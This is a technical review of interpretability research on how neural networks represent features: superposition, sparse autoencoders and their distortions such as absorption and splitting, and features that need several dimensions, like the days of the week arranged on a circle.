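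Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case that shows how sharing can reduce error. Suppose a layer has only one number to store two features, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the layer stores the first feature and always guesses 0 for the second, the expected squared error is p. If it stores the difference between them, errors occur only when both features are active. They then cancel and both readouts are wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

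Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They suggested that a real network might be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, but cautioned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

The evidence from language models is still indirect. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models for small groups of neurons that detect compound words. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons in the early layers distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of words. Neurons in those layers that detect compounds also respond to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.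 According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model is due to superposition.

### Computing with stored features

A network also has to combine the features it stores, for instance to detect that a question concerns both Texas and a capital city. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if features a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Detecting every possible pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

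*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compute all the pairs at once with fewer neurons. The method connects each neuron to a random set of features, and the neuron becomes active if at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both Texas and "capital" shows whether both are present. Some of these neurons also respond to other pairs, but this is rare when few features are active, so the average is nearly correct. For m features, the number of neurons grows only like a power of log m, or roughly like √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the logarithmic factors, (log₂ m)⁸, is already about 25 billion for a million features.

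Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network needs far more neurons to compute features than to store the same number of them, if it must be able to perform any task in a large family. Their argument counts the bits needed to specify a task. Suppose a network must produce a million different pairs in whatever order someone requests. Its weights must encode which of the possible orders was requested, and that takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one layer of about 1,520 by 1,520. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers of width n can compute at most about n²/log n such features, but it can store a number that grows exponentially with n. Hänni and colleagues' construction can use fewer neurons than this limit requires because it performs one fixed task, so its weights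 don't have to encode a choice among tasks.

Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pair of concepts readable. A probe that detects "Texas and capital" in a trained model may therefore have found something the model never learned to compute and does not use.

Whether training leads networks to compute in superposition is also uncertain, and the review describes a dispute over one test case. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended part of the task that mixed the features together, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean task. With the usual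 squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this case it depended on the error measure used.

### Smith's objection

Finding many features that have directions does not show that everything in a network is such a feature. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong version holds that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in his own name, considered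 the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. A plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depends on the strong version.

Smith's main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knows something without storing that knowledge as a separate item. A chess player may picture the board and recall a rule about knights, but something still has to apply the rule to the picture. If that required another stored rule, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must simply have the right habits. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero. If it prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep came out better, the preference is real, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere in the system. AlphaZero runs its search outside its neural network, so the example shows only that unstored knowledge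 is possible. Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model.

He also argued that finding a feature can postpone the difficult part, which is explaining how the network computes it. A direction labeled "Arabic" might respond only to Arabic letters, or it might also depend on grammar, and the label would be the same in either case.

One reader replied that existing methods cannot tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true with features people don't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hypothesis's description would count against it, and he cited features that need several dimensions. He expected defenders to respond by widening the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had already written that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to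 be. A flexible definition makes the strong hypothesis easier to defend but harder to test.

Another reader gave a reason to expect directions. When a network makes a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary, an input's position along the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives its distance on either side. Smith replied that such arguments make directions plausible, but that how much networks rely on them is an empirical question.

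Shi and colleagues note that claims about superposition need only the weak version, so the objection does not undermine most of the results above. Smith later reviewed *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* and judged that his general argument had been correct and had anticipated a shift away from the strong version.

### Regions in place of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, raise the separate problem that the meaning of a direction can depend on the length of the vector. Doubling an activation vector leaves its direction unchanged but can push neurons in later layers across their thresholds, changing which features they represent. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the image classifier's output changed to cheetah.

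Black and colleagues propose looking at regions instead. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of its inputs in two with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. The boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a region the same neurons are active, so the network reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant. Each region has a code of ones and zeros showing which neurons are active. The three readouts in the plane, for example, create six wedges of 60 degrees each. The wedge around w₁ has the code 100, and the wedge halfway between w₁ and w₂ has 110. Neighbouring regions usually have similar formulas, and Black and colleagues suggest treating a group of neighbouring regions as the basic unit of meaning.

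They tested three predictions. The first was that each small region should have one meaning, even where neurons have several. When they grouped activation vectors from an image network and from GPT-2 by closeness, most groups had a single recognizable theme, such as strings of DNA. Grouping by the codes of ones and zeros also worked. The second prediction was that boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in a trained network but not in an untrained one, although the difference was small. The third prediction was that, as a vector grows or shrinks, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, because answers also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

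The polytope view describes a ReLU network exactly, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues had no method for turning the regions into individually understandable features. They were not sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Their experiments also gave some support to treating directions as features. In GPT-2, directions found with a standard statistical method mostly kept a single meaning across many regions, even though individual neurons were highly polysemantic.

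## Learned dictionaries and the search for smallest concepts

When a layer stores features in superposition, researchers have to recover the features' directions from its activation vectors, without knowing how many features there are or what they mean. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns a list of directions called a dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the smallest concepts, from which the original network builds all its others.

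### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that an activation vector x has n numbers and the dictionary has m latents, where m is usually much larger than n.

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for each latent and adds an offset, W_enc x + b_enc.
2. An activation rule σ sets most of the results to zero. This gives the activations, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). A latent is active if its value is above zero.
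3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d_i by its activation f_i and adds up the results, x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for activity, and λ sets its weight.

The encoder gets one weighted sum per latent, so it cannot search for the best combination as the decoders in compressed sensing can.

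Early versions used a ReLU as the activation rule and the sum of all activations as S(f). This penalty shrinks the activations. If the directions are at right angles, the loss is lowest when every activation is λ/2 below the feature's true strength, or zero if the strength is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.75 and a strength of 0.2 becomes 0. Later activation rules avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

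The size of the dictionary and the number of active latents largely determine what an autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. As the dictionaries grew, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44.

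Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders do not find such a set.

### How sparsity produces composite latents

Larger dictionaries often contain more specific latents. Researchers at Anthropic found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, in a smaller dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called splitting, and it raises the question of which level of detail is elementary.

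Splitting can also produce latents that are not elementary. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though colour and shape vary independently.

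Absorption is a less visible distortion that affects broad concepts. Suppose the directions for "is a city" and "is Paris" are perpendicular unit vectors, w_city and w_Paris. Paris is always a city, so a text about Paris has the vector w_city + w_Paris. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this vector exactly, with both latents active at strength 1. But if the Paris latent points along (w_city + w_Paris)/√2, it can reconstruct the vector by itself, with an activation of √2. This reduces the number of active latents from two to one and the sum of activations from 2 to about 1.41.

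For this to work, the city latent has to stay off when the text is about Paris. The encoder can do this with a single weighted sum, since measuring along w_city − w_Paris gives 1 for Rome and 0 for Paris. The latent then responds to every city except Paris. Someone who labelled it from its strongest examples would call it a city latent and have no reason to suspect the exception. *A is for Absorption*, which named the effect, introduces a way to detect it and reports finding it across hundreds of dictionaries trained on language models. According to the paper, optimizing for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity does not seem to prevent it.

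Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too small and features tend to occur together. Suppose there is room for "city" but not for "tourism", and 30% of texts about cities also concern tourism, with both features at strength 1. A latent that adds only w_city to the reconstruction of every city text leaves an average squared error of 0.3. If it adds w_city + 0.3 w_tourism, the error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The mixture is wrong for every text but has a lower average error, so training moves the latent toward it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, list the distortion of narrow dictionaries by correlated features among the method's known problems.

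### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues used a technique they call stitching to test whether small dictionaries are complete. They took a latent from a larger dictionary, added its contribution to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction, and measured the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary, so it can replace its counterparts there but should not be added to them.

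Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they sorted latents by direction. In GPT-2, latents whose largest overlap with any direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they used 0.7 as the threshold. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of these responds to "make sure" and overlaps with its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary by only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was higher by 0.59, and the larger dictionary's by 0.29.

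Leask and colleagues then expanded a dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, adding the novel latents and swapping groups of the others. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely and describe other information coarsely.

Some of the latents that could be swapped in resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble "blue" and "square". To find out whether such latents have parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one instead of on activation vectors. It learned 2,304 meta-latents from the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and used an average of four meta-latents per direction. It broke the "Einstein" latent down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", along with astronomy, electricity and words that start with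 a capital E. It broke the rugby latent down into a combination that included sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

The researchers checked these breakdowns by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and having it pick the latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

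In this experiment, Einstein resembles Colin in Hinton's network, which represents him as an overlap of broader categories. But the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. With only 2,304 entries for 49,152 directions, the autoencoder also has to describe most directions as combinations, whether or not they are elementary. The experiment is good evidence that latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

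A canonical dictionary should also come out the same when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares pairs of dictionaries whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With 512 latents, 91.8% of directions had a match in the other dictionary with an overlap of at least 0.7. The share was 87.0% with 4,096 latents and 54.5% with 32,768.

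### Features that do not form a dictionary

Some interpretability researchers raise a more basic objection, that a model's features need not form a dictionary even if every feature has a direction.

They argue from a thought experiment about a network with features for a thousand animals, all stored in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and the direction for "elephant" is a particular combination of them. Some parts of the network read along the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read along the size direction, which the network also uses for houses and economies. Both "elephant" and "size" are features by the usual standard, since the network represents them as directions and uses them.

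The vector for an elephant equals both a single elephant direction and a sum of fifty attributes. If a dictionary includes both kinds of feature at full strength, the resulting vector is twice as long as the real one. Halving the strengths corrects the length, but the latents' activations then no longer match the values the network uses. A diagram of the network's connections would show half of an elephant fact coming from "elephant" and the other half spread over the fifty attributes.

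Restricting the dictionary to animals or to attributes does not help. With only animals, everything that depends on size appears to depend on a thousand animals, and with only attributes, every fact about elephants appears to depend on fifty attributes.

One objection is that the animals in this example are just bundles of attributes. The network could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, so the attributes seem to be the real elements. The reply is that, even so, parts of the network read the elephant direction in particular, and a description in terms of attributes hides those parts, just as a description in terms of neurons would. The example shows that writing activation vectors as a sum of all the features requires an assumption beyond each feature having a direction, but not how often real networks violate that assumption.

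### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from that assumption and ask what would follow. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis in which the sum is exact, at most K of the M features are active for any input, no strength is negative, and different combinations of features stay clearly distinguishable. They call these features atomic.

They prove from the postulate that, if the inputs are varied enough, no dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active latents per input than the dictionary of atoms. The dictionary of atoms is also unique, in that any other exact dictionary with the same size and the same limit on active latents differs only in the order of its entries. A smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2K latents for some input. If a network had 100,000 atoms with at most 50 active at a time, a dictionary with 99,999 entries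 would need at least 100 active latents for some input.

"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because every set of K atoms has to occur together, with strengths that do not follow a fixed pattern. This rules out the blue square. A single "blue square" latent describes the combination exactly if colour and shape always have a strength of 1, but not if their strengths vary separately, because one direction can represent only one ratio between them.

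Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M and reconstruct vectors only approximately. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes, among other things, that no atom always appears with another. A dictionary of size m with a nearly optimal error then recovers every atom i for which

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where p_i is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. In other words, a small dictionary should contain the most common atoms, and larger ones should add rarer atoms without losing the common ones.

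This is because composite latents are inefficient when their parts occur separately. With a dictionary that has "blue square" but no "blue", representing a blue circle would require adding a latent that cancels the square. The theorem's guarantee is modest, however. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 32 times larger is sure to recover only about 5.7 times as many. In the researchers' simulations, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

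### Testing the atomic theory

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and that a large enough dictionary should contain both broad concepts and the specific ones beneath them.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that search software can compare texts. They collected embeddings of about 90 million texts and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. They have not tested the predictions on the residual stream of a language model that writes text, but they call this a natural next step.

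For the first prediction, they looked for one-to-one matches with an overlap of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) of directions persisted, with a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. The shares were lower at other sizes. In the Gemini dictionaries, they were 59.2% at 512 latents and 48.5% at 32,768, although directions in the latter had to match only two larger dictionaries. The number of persistent Gemini directions still rose with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

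To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections share some texts, which probably raises the figures for both methods, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the percentages.

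The third prediction conflicts most directly with the case for absorption. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level, the best single latent matched the labels most closely, on average, in one of the two largest dictionaries. No dictionary detected continents reliably until the researchers embedded a question such as "what continent is Paris in" instead of the city's name.

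Words that begin with "a" are an example of a broad concept that disappears and comes back. The table gives, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words that activated the main "a" latent in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, most of the words had come to activate separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contained part of the "a" direction, as in the Paris pattern. The largest dictionary had a nearly complete "a" latent and latents for the specific beginnings. Peng and colleagues call the middle stage "mesoscale" splitting and compare its composite latents to molecules that later break up into atoms.

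The larger dictionaries may have avoided the problem because of another difference rather than their size. They were also allowed more active latents, 128 for the largest and 32 for the one with 2,048. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from forcing descriptions to be too short. *A is for Absorption* conflicts with this conclusion because it found that changing the sparsity is not enough, but the two studies used different kinds of model, so neither result refutes the other.

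Other researchers have tried to solve the problem by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, for example, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so the smaller ones must keep the broad concepts. If Peng and colleagues are right, ordinary dictionaries with enough latents and suitable sparsity would make such designs less necessary.

### Representational atoms

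Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, also describe activation vectors as sparse sums of atoms, but they ask how to judge whether proposed units qualify as atoms. One of their two scores, fidelity, is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the units reproduce, with a maximum of 1.

Stability measures whether different combinations of units can be told apart, not whether training gives the same result twice. It builds on the coherence condition from compressed sensing, μ < 1/(2K − 1). A single pair of similar directions would make a whole dictionary fail this condition, so Hu and colleagues measure how much of the dictionary satisfies it. If 95% of inputs use at most 10 units (K = 10), and 95% of pairs of units overlap by less than 1/19, or about 0.053, the stability is at least 0.95.

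By these measures, neurons have high fidelity, because they are the numbers the network itself computes, but low stability. Latents from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were generally more stable and less faithful than neurons. Hu and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders, whose latents can be active with positive or negative values if they pass a learned threshold. These reached a fidelity of 0.97 and a stability above 0.99 for the language model Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.76 and 0.67 for the larger of two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Part of the gap comes from the training data, since Gemma Scope's dictionaries were made for general text and the new ones for the kind of data in the test.

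High scores do not show that a set of units is the network's own. Hu and colleagues measure overlap in a geometry calculated from the proposed units, because stretching the activation space changes ordinary angles even when the next layer undoes the stretch and the outputs stay the same. If there are exactly as many units as dimensions and none is a combination of the others, this geometry always places them at right angles. Any such set, including a random one, then gets a perfect score on both measures. The scores can rule out bad candidates, but choosing between good ones requires another criterion.

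To assess whether people can make sense of the units, Hu and colleagues sampled ten units from each autoencoder at each location in the models and judged what share of the inputs that activated a unit fit a single concept. Across 40 combinations of model, data and type of autoencoder, more stable units tended to be more consistent in meaning (a rank correlation of 0.71).

Consistent units can still differ from human concepts. In the HowNet database, experts describe word meanings with about 2,500 basic elements called sememes. For each sememe, Hu and colleagues looked for an atom that responds to the same words. Only about 1% of sememes matched a single atom almost exactly. Most needed more than six atoms, usually from different layers, and sememes that cover more words needed more atoms.

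Some of the improvement from combining atoms was inevitable, as it was with Mu and Andreas's formulas for neurons. The search kept adding whichever atom most improved the match, and for Gemma 2 2B it could choose from about 3.8 million atoms across 26 layers. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers did not match better, but this does not address the number of atoms available to the search. Their result that single atoms rarely match a sememe does not have this problem, since the search for the best single atom had the same millions to choose from.

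Hu and colleagues infer that atoms are finer than human semantic primitives, but absorption could produce a similar pattern. If an "animal" latent did not activate for dogs and cats, recovering the full category would require the dog and cat latents too.

### When two latents are the same

The disagreement between Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues is smaller than their titles suggest. Both find that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, as the atomic theory implies for any dictionary smaller than M. Leask and colleagues search a larger dictionary for latents missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues search a smaller dictionary for latents that survive in larger ones. Both searches succeed when a dictionary keeps its old entries as it grows.

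The two studies disagree about which latents are composite. Leask and colleagues explain latents of a large dictionary as combinations of a few broad ones. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing a latent from a dictionary of 4,096 as a mixture of latents from their largest dictionary, including ones for the word "transform", the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers. Writing one set of directions in terms of another does not show which set is more basic. The studies also differed in how many latents they allowed to be active. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used around 40 at every size above the smallest few, so on Peng and colleagues' account the larger ones may have been too restricted to separate into atoms.

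The theoretical dispute about absorption turns on how strongly a network represents broad and specific concepts. If a text has a strength of p for "city" and q for "Paris", then

p w_city + q w_Paris = (p − q) w_city + q (w_city + w_Paris).

The right-hand side is the absorbed version and gives the same vector. Because activations cannot be negative, this version works only if p is at least as large as q. If a specific concept is never stronger than its parent, absorption is always possible. Peng and colleagues' proof for hierarchies allows specific concepts to be stronger, so absorption is not always possible. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the latents are active on nearly the right inputs and does not determine the directions uniquely.

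The results of both studies also depend on what counts as a match. An overlap of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. The absorbed Paris latent has an overlap of 0.71 with both "city" and "Paris", so at a threshold of 0.7 it could match either.

Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three ways to compare latents: by their directions, by the inputs that activate them, and by how the network's output changes when they are removed. They prove that the first two can give completely different results, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly. Two latents can share a direction but never be active together, as when one latent splits into a latent for letters and another for digits. Latents that are always active together can also point at right angles. If the output depends linearly on the activation vector, the similarity of two latents' effects cannot exceed the similarity of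 their activations. Matching directions are therefore weak evidence that two latents have the same function.

Peng and colleagues repeated their main test with activations instead of directions, and 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 still persisted. Splitting can slip past this test as well. By Suvorikova and colleagues' formula, if a latent splits into parts, the similarity between the original and each part is the square root of that part's share of the original's squared activation. For two equal halves, it is √0.5, or about 0.71, so each half would narrowly count as the original. (Peng and colleagues used a slightly different measure, which gives nearly the same value for rare features.)

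Suvorikova and colleagues propose dividing each latent among several counterparts instead of matching it to one. In their idealized model of absorption, if Paris accounts for 10% of the squared activation of a complete "city" latent, their method assigns 10% of that latent to the other dictionary's Paris latent and 90% to its incomplete city latent. The shares are harder to interpret in a full dictionary, because all the latents compete for counterparts.

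Neither these comparisons nor the uniqueness theorem resolves the problem in the elephant example. An autoencoder trained on that network could describe each animal with one active latent for the animal itself or with fifty for its attributes. Under the theorem, the dictionary of animals would be the unique efficient one, and researchers would find it at every dictionary size large enough to hold all the animals. That dictionary would have no entry for "size" or "furriness", although the network would still use both.

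## Concepts that need more than one number

A latent represents a concept with one number, its activation. This suits a concept such as "is in French", which is either absent or present to some degree. Other concepts have values arranged in an order or a cycle, such as years, days of the week, or colours on a colour wheel. A network may represent such a concept as a shape in several dimensions, in which case no single direction represents it.

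### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero, each day is about 51.4 degrees from the next, and its position is a pair of numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. The table shows the result if a network keeps only one number, either the cosine or the position along an axis tilted by 10 degrees. The last column is the change along the tilted axis from adding two days.

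| Day | Cosine | Tilted axis | Change on adding two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.03 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.75 | −1.56 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.91 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.81 | +0.42 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.96 | +1.44 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.39 | +1.37 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.27 |

The cosine gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. The tilted axis separates all seven days, but adding two days changes the value by a different amount for each day. If the seven days sit at different points on a line, no single rule of the form "multiply by a, then add b" can move every day forward by two. Applying such a rule seven times would move each day forward 14 days, back to where it started, so a⁷ must equal 1 and a must be 1. The seven additions of b must then total zero, so b is zero and the rule doesn't move any day.

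With both numbers, one rule works for every day:

x′ = −0.22x − 0.97y, y′ = 0.97x − 0.22y

Adding two days is a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn, which takes Monday, (1, 0), to Wednesday, (−0.22, 0.97), and Saturday to Monday. Two numbers are convenient but not necessary, since a network could instead memorize the seven answers.

### Irreducible features

Any two unrelated features form a two-dimensional picture if someone plots them together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that excludes such cases. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts, (a, b) = Rf + c, that meet at least one of these conditions:

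1. The parts are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
2. The inputs form two groups that do not overlap, and in one group b is always zero. An example might be a feature with a separate axis for each breed of dog, where only one breed is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. The days of the week on a circle fail the first condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days. If the definition is taken strictly, however, seven exact points meet the second condition, because a rotation and shift can move the line through any two of them onto the axis where b is zero.

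Engels and colleagues relax the definition into two scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits in a narrow straight band. They set the band's half-width at a tenth of the inputs' typical distance from its centre line. If the seven days of the week were equally common and lay on an exact circle, no such band would hold more than two of them, so the mixture index would be 29%. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

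To find candidates, the researchers grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time and scored the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the points formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

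### What the interventions showed

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 although it has the circles, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

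The intervention on the two larger models had four steps.

1. Within the five directions along which the activation vectors vary most, find a plane where the days lie on a circle.
2. Move the point for the prompt's day to the position of another day.
3. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the old answer to the new one.

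In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When the researchers tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane therefore carries the information about the starting day that later layers use. The experiment does not show that those layers add days by rotating the activation within the plane.

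In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead uses ordinary addition. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, which a calculation on the circle of months could not have distinguished.

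The timing is also evidence against rotation. The model combines its two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but probes could not reliably find the circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The addition uses different circles. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, which fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10 or more numbers, so 4 and 14 share a position on the circle for 10. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The calculation therefore involves features with more than one dimension, but not the one a plot of the months would suggest. The researchers warn that other models may work differently.

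### Counting along a curve

A model that predicts text with a fixed line width also has to predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compute whether the next word fits.

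A single weighted sum explains 98.5% of the variation in the character count, but the model represents the count along more than one direction. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the count within these six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line. Erasing them had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

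Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension is not enough, partly because it limits how well a model can tell counts apart. If 150 counts are spaced far enough apart on a line to distinguish them, the largest need very long vectors. Transformers handle such vectors badly because they repeatedly rescale their activations. Placing the counts on a curve instead keeps the vectors at similar lengths.

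The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. If each quantity were a single number, the result would be their product, which keeps growing with the count and does not indicate when the line is nearly full. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the result peaks shortly before the end of the line. The weights of particular heads perform this rotation. In the residual stream, matching positions on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but after the head's weights are applied, the similarity between each count and the slightly larger width reaches nearly 1. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different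 offsets.

If a concept lies on a curve, distances along the curve may also have a meaning. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them. They assume that the cosine similarity between the vectors for nearby values is a function g(d²) of that distance alone. If the vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2g(d²), or about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each short step along the curve is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, and because this factor is the same everywhere, longer distances along the curve scale by it too.

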